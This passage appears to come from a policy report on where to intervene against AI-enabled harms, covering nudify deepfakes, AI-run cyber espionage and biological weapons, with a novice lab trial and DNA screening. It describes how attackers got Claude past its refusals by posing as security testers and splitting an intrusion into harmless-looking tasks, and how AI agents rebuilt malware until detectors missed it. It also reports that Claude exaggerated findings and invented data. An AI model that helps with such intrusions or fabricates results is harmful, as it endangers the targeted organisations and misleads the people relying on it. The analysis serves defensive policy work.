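Refusals by companies such as xAI do not affect open-weight models. More than 200 nudify services are built on openly available models, according to *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025), and a user with some technical skill does not need a service. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) found that users of the forum 4chan shared models, techniques and links to commercial sites. The table compares who could still act in each case.

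| Step | The user visits a nudify site | The user runs a model at home |
|---|---|---|
| Find the tool | Search engines; app stores; advertising and social media platforms | Sites that distribute models; forums |
| Pay for it | Payment companies; app stores; banks | Nobody, if the model is free |
| Make the picture | The site; its hosting and login suppliers | Nobody |
| Share it | Social media and messaging companies; forums | The same companies |
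| Deal with the consequences | Platforms that remove pictures; police; schools and employers | The same people |

The sites that distribute models are therefore the last suppliers that can act before a home user makes the picture. Researchers have found nearly 35,000 downloadable models adapted to imitate particular real people. Removing these would have little effect on honest users, but anyone who already had a copy could keep using it or upload it elsewhere.

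Pressuring nudify sites is still worthwhile because they attract users mainly by requiring no skill. A teenager who would use a free website on impulse may not bother to install a model. Nobody has measured how many users would give up if these sites closed, and that number matters more than how many sites close.

### An AI model that carries out the intrusion

In network intrusions, models have gone from advising attackers to carrying out the attacks. When a model carries out most of an intrusion, the company that runs it has a record of most of the crime, rather than only a few of the attacker's questions.

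Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation by a group that, according to the company, was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful. Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, from studying the networks to sorting the stolen data. People chose the targets and approved the most important decisions, such as what to steal.

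Claude's training to refuse harmful requests did not prevent this. The operators claimed to be testing their clients' defences, and their software divided the attack into tasks that looked legitimate on their own. The sustained activity eventually triggered detection. At the attack's peak, Claude was handling several requests a second, which no person could have typed. Anthropic spent the next ten days investigating the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying affected organisations.

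The monitoring detected the campaign, but only after the group had broken into some organisations. Anthropic doesn't say when the campaign began, so outsiders can't tell how long detection took. Claude also hindered the operators by exaggerating its findings and sometimes inventing data, so they had to check its work. Better models may make fewer of these errors and so hinder attackers less.

### Reviewing the account instead of the request

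Monitoring becomes more valuable as the model does more of the work, because the attacker sends more requests that could trigger an alarm. Suppose an intrusion takes 100 requests, and each independently has a 2% chance of triggering an alarm. If the company only refuses the flagged request, the attacker rewords it and loses a few minutes. If an alarm leads the company to review the whole account, the chance of at least one review is 1 − 0.98<sup>100</sup>, or about 87%.

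Honest security testers would trigger alarms too. If each request had a 1% chance of triggering a review, a tester who made 100 requests would have about a 63% chance of being reviewed. The company therefore needs other evidence about its customers, such as the vetting it does for tiered access. It can also look at how customers organise their work. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that the most dangerous users stood out by how they coordinated AI agents and no longer by their technical skill.

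Vetting does not help when the attacker uses somebody else's access. In one case in Anthropic's September 2026 report, criminals stole a company's API key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Vetting the account's owner would have found an honest customer. Anthropic's rule that organisations in its cyber programme replace their keys every seven days would have shortened the criminals' access considerably.

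The same report describes a Russian espionage group that targeted more than 20 organisations. When security software recognised one of the group's tools, AI agents automatically rebuilt the tool until the software no longer recognised it. Attackers used to need days or weeks of work to replace a blocked tool. If a model can do this with little effort, defenders gain more by removing something the model can't produce, such as the stolen login that gives the attacker access.

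Watching accounts offers less of an advantage in the most important later case. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system whose agents examined newly published software fixes, identified the flaws they repaired and exploited those flaws automatically. Google's analysts believe that no person took part in any stage of the intrusion, although the sentence Otto quotes from their report refers only to finding and exploiting flaws. Data on the hackers' server suggested that they were targeting French media, entertainment and education websites.

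The system combined leading AI models with models that the hackers ran themselves. A company that supplied one of the models would have seen only that model's part of the work. If the hackers' own models became good enough to do everything, no AI company would see any of it. Google's evidence included victims' data and Russian-language comments in the attackers' code. Google also found that such tools leave conspicuous traces, so the organisations under attack can still detect the intrusion, whichever model carries it out.

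They can also install fixes faster, since an attack based on a published fix works only against those who have not installed it. Installing fixes faster doesn't protect them from flaws the software's maker doesn't know about. Google counted 22 such flaws that attackers used in August 2026, up from an average of eight a month in 2025.

When a hosted model carries out most of an intrusion, monitoring accounts is more useful than refusing single requests, but neither can replace protecting the network itself. Payment controls matter for ransom attacks, because the gang has to collect the money, but not for espionage.

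### Weapons for which one failure is too many

Very few people have tried to kill large numbers of people with biological weapons, so an analyst has hardly any cases from which to write a script, and most of the steps would be guesses about what an attacker could do. Evaluators also can't introduce a safeguard in stages and see where offenders go, as they could with a bank's hold on payments, because a single case of displacement might kill thousands of people.

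Mass-casualty weapons are the best case for strict restrictions on the model. Anderljung and Hazell's conditions apply to the most dangerous weapons knowledge much better than they do to fraud, because the possible harm is enormous and few honest users need the information. Suppose a restriction costs honest researchers £50 million a year in lost work, and an attack would cause £1 trillion of harm. The restriction is worthwhile if it reduces the annual chance of an attack by more than 1 in 20,000.

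Nobody could confirm such a small reduction by counting attacks, and the same calculation can justify almost any restriction if the imagined disaster is large enough. Developers therefore need other evidence about whether a model would help an attacker.

Anthropic's September 2026 report also describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for biological research with both beneficial and dangerous applications. It does not claim they meant any harm. In one case, a researcher spent weeks planning work on a dangerous virus. Filters on the stronger models confined the researcher to two of Anthropic's weakest ones, which mostly provided clerical help. This suggests a restriction can be useful even when it doesn't stop the user completely, as long as the substitute is much worse.

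In another case, a platform serving dozens of researchers used a competitor's more permissive model for requests that Claude would refuse. Its operator regained access to Claude within days of being banned. A strict policy at one company will therefore achieve little if others offer equally capable models without one. Anthropic also found that its filters could not reliably detect an expert's intent, and concluded that companies should offer the most advanced biological capabilities only to trusted users.

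### A trial with 153 novices

The best public evidence about how much AI helps beginners in a laboratory comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 153 people with little laboratory experience had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks that stood in for the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, but only a random half could use AI. That half had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology.

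| Result | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells, the first core task | 55.3% | 68.8% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. From the combined results of all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62 times. Participants with AI also tended to get further, and more of them completed 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

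The trial is good evidence that these models did not turn most beginners into competent virologists. The models often gave wrong answers on the DNA assembly task, and participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Participants seem to have been limited by their manual skill and their ability to recognise mistakes, which text could not easily improve.

It is much weaker evidence that AI made no difference. So few people finished that even if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the researchers would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

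The models are also more than a year old, and the participants were beginners. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, and a trained scientist would be better at spotting the rest. The trial therefore supports looking for controls in the laboratory, but it does not justify relaxing restrictions on current models.

### Screening orders for DNA

Participants in the trial worked in a fully equipped laboratory with DNA ready to use. Someone working outside such a laboratory would have to obtain the equipment and DNA, which creates an intervention point that does not depend on any AI model.

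Laboratories commonly buy DNA from companies that make it to order. A company can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and, if it matches, check whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. The company knows exactly what it is about to ship and to whom, whereas screening requests to an AI model depends on judging what somebody might do with the answer. Most orders match nothing on the list, so screening need not delay many honest customers.

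Screening has some of the same weaknesses as refusals. A customer turned away by one company can try another, so nearly all suppliers need to screen orders and warn one another about suspicious ones. Screening against a list of known dangers may also miss new ones. Covering laboratories that make their own DNA would require controls on the equipment as well.

DNA screening also would not stop someone who already has the virus. In Anthropic's case of the researcher confined to weak models, the research group probably had samples, so screening would have been of little use. The restriction on the model did limit the help the researcher got.

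The two controls are therefore more useful together. If each stopped 90% of attempts and their failures were unrelated, only 1% would get past both. In practice the failures are probably related, because a well-equipped state laboratory is more likely than a beginner to get past either control. The combination should work best against people with few resources, who also depend most on a model's help.

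### Features that favour early or late intervention

The order that suited the false payment request does not apply to every harm. The following features help predict where a measure is likely to be most useful.

| Feature | Favours acting early, on the model or access to it | Favours acting later |
|---|---|---|
| Whether someone can undo the harm | Hardly at all, as with deaths or a picture that has spread | Partly, as when a bank returns stolen money |
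| What a request reveals | Its purpose is usually clear | It looks like ordinary work |
| Which models can help | A few hosted ones | Many, including open-weight ones |
| What the offender still needs | Little that anyone else controls | An account, a message channel or a material that is hard to replace |
| How often the harm happens | Too rarely to learn from failures | Often enough to measure and correct a policy |

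These features can favour different controls. Sexual deepfakes are hard to undo and requests for them are easy to recognise, which favours refusals, but many people use open-weight models, whose use developers cannot control. The best additional measures therefore target the middle of the script, through the companies that make nudify sites easy to find, use and pay for. For mass-casualty weapons, the severity of the harm justifies both early and late controls, even if each appears to add little.

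Restricting access to the strongest hosted models helps against network intrusions only until open-weight models catch up. Software makers and network owners therefore have a matter of months to find and repair the flaws that a new model could exploit.
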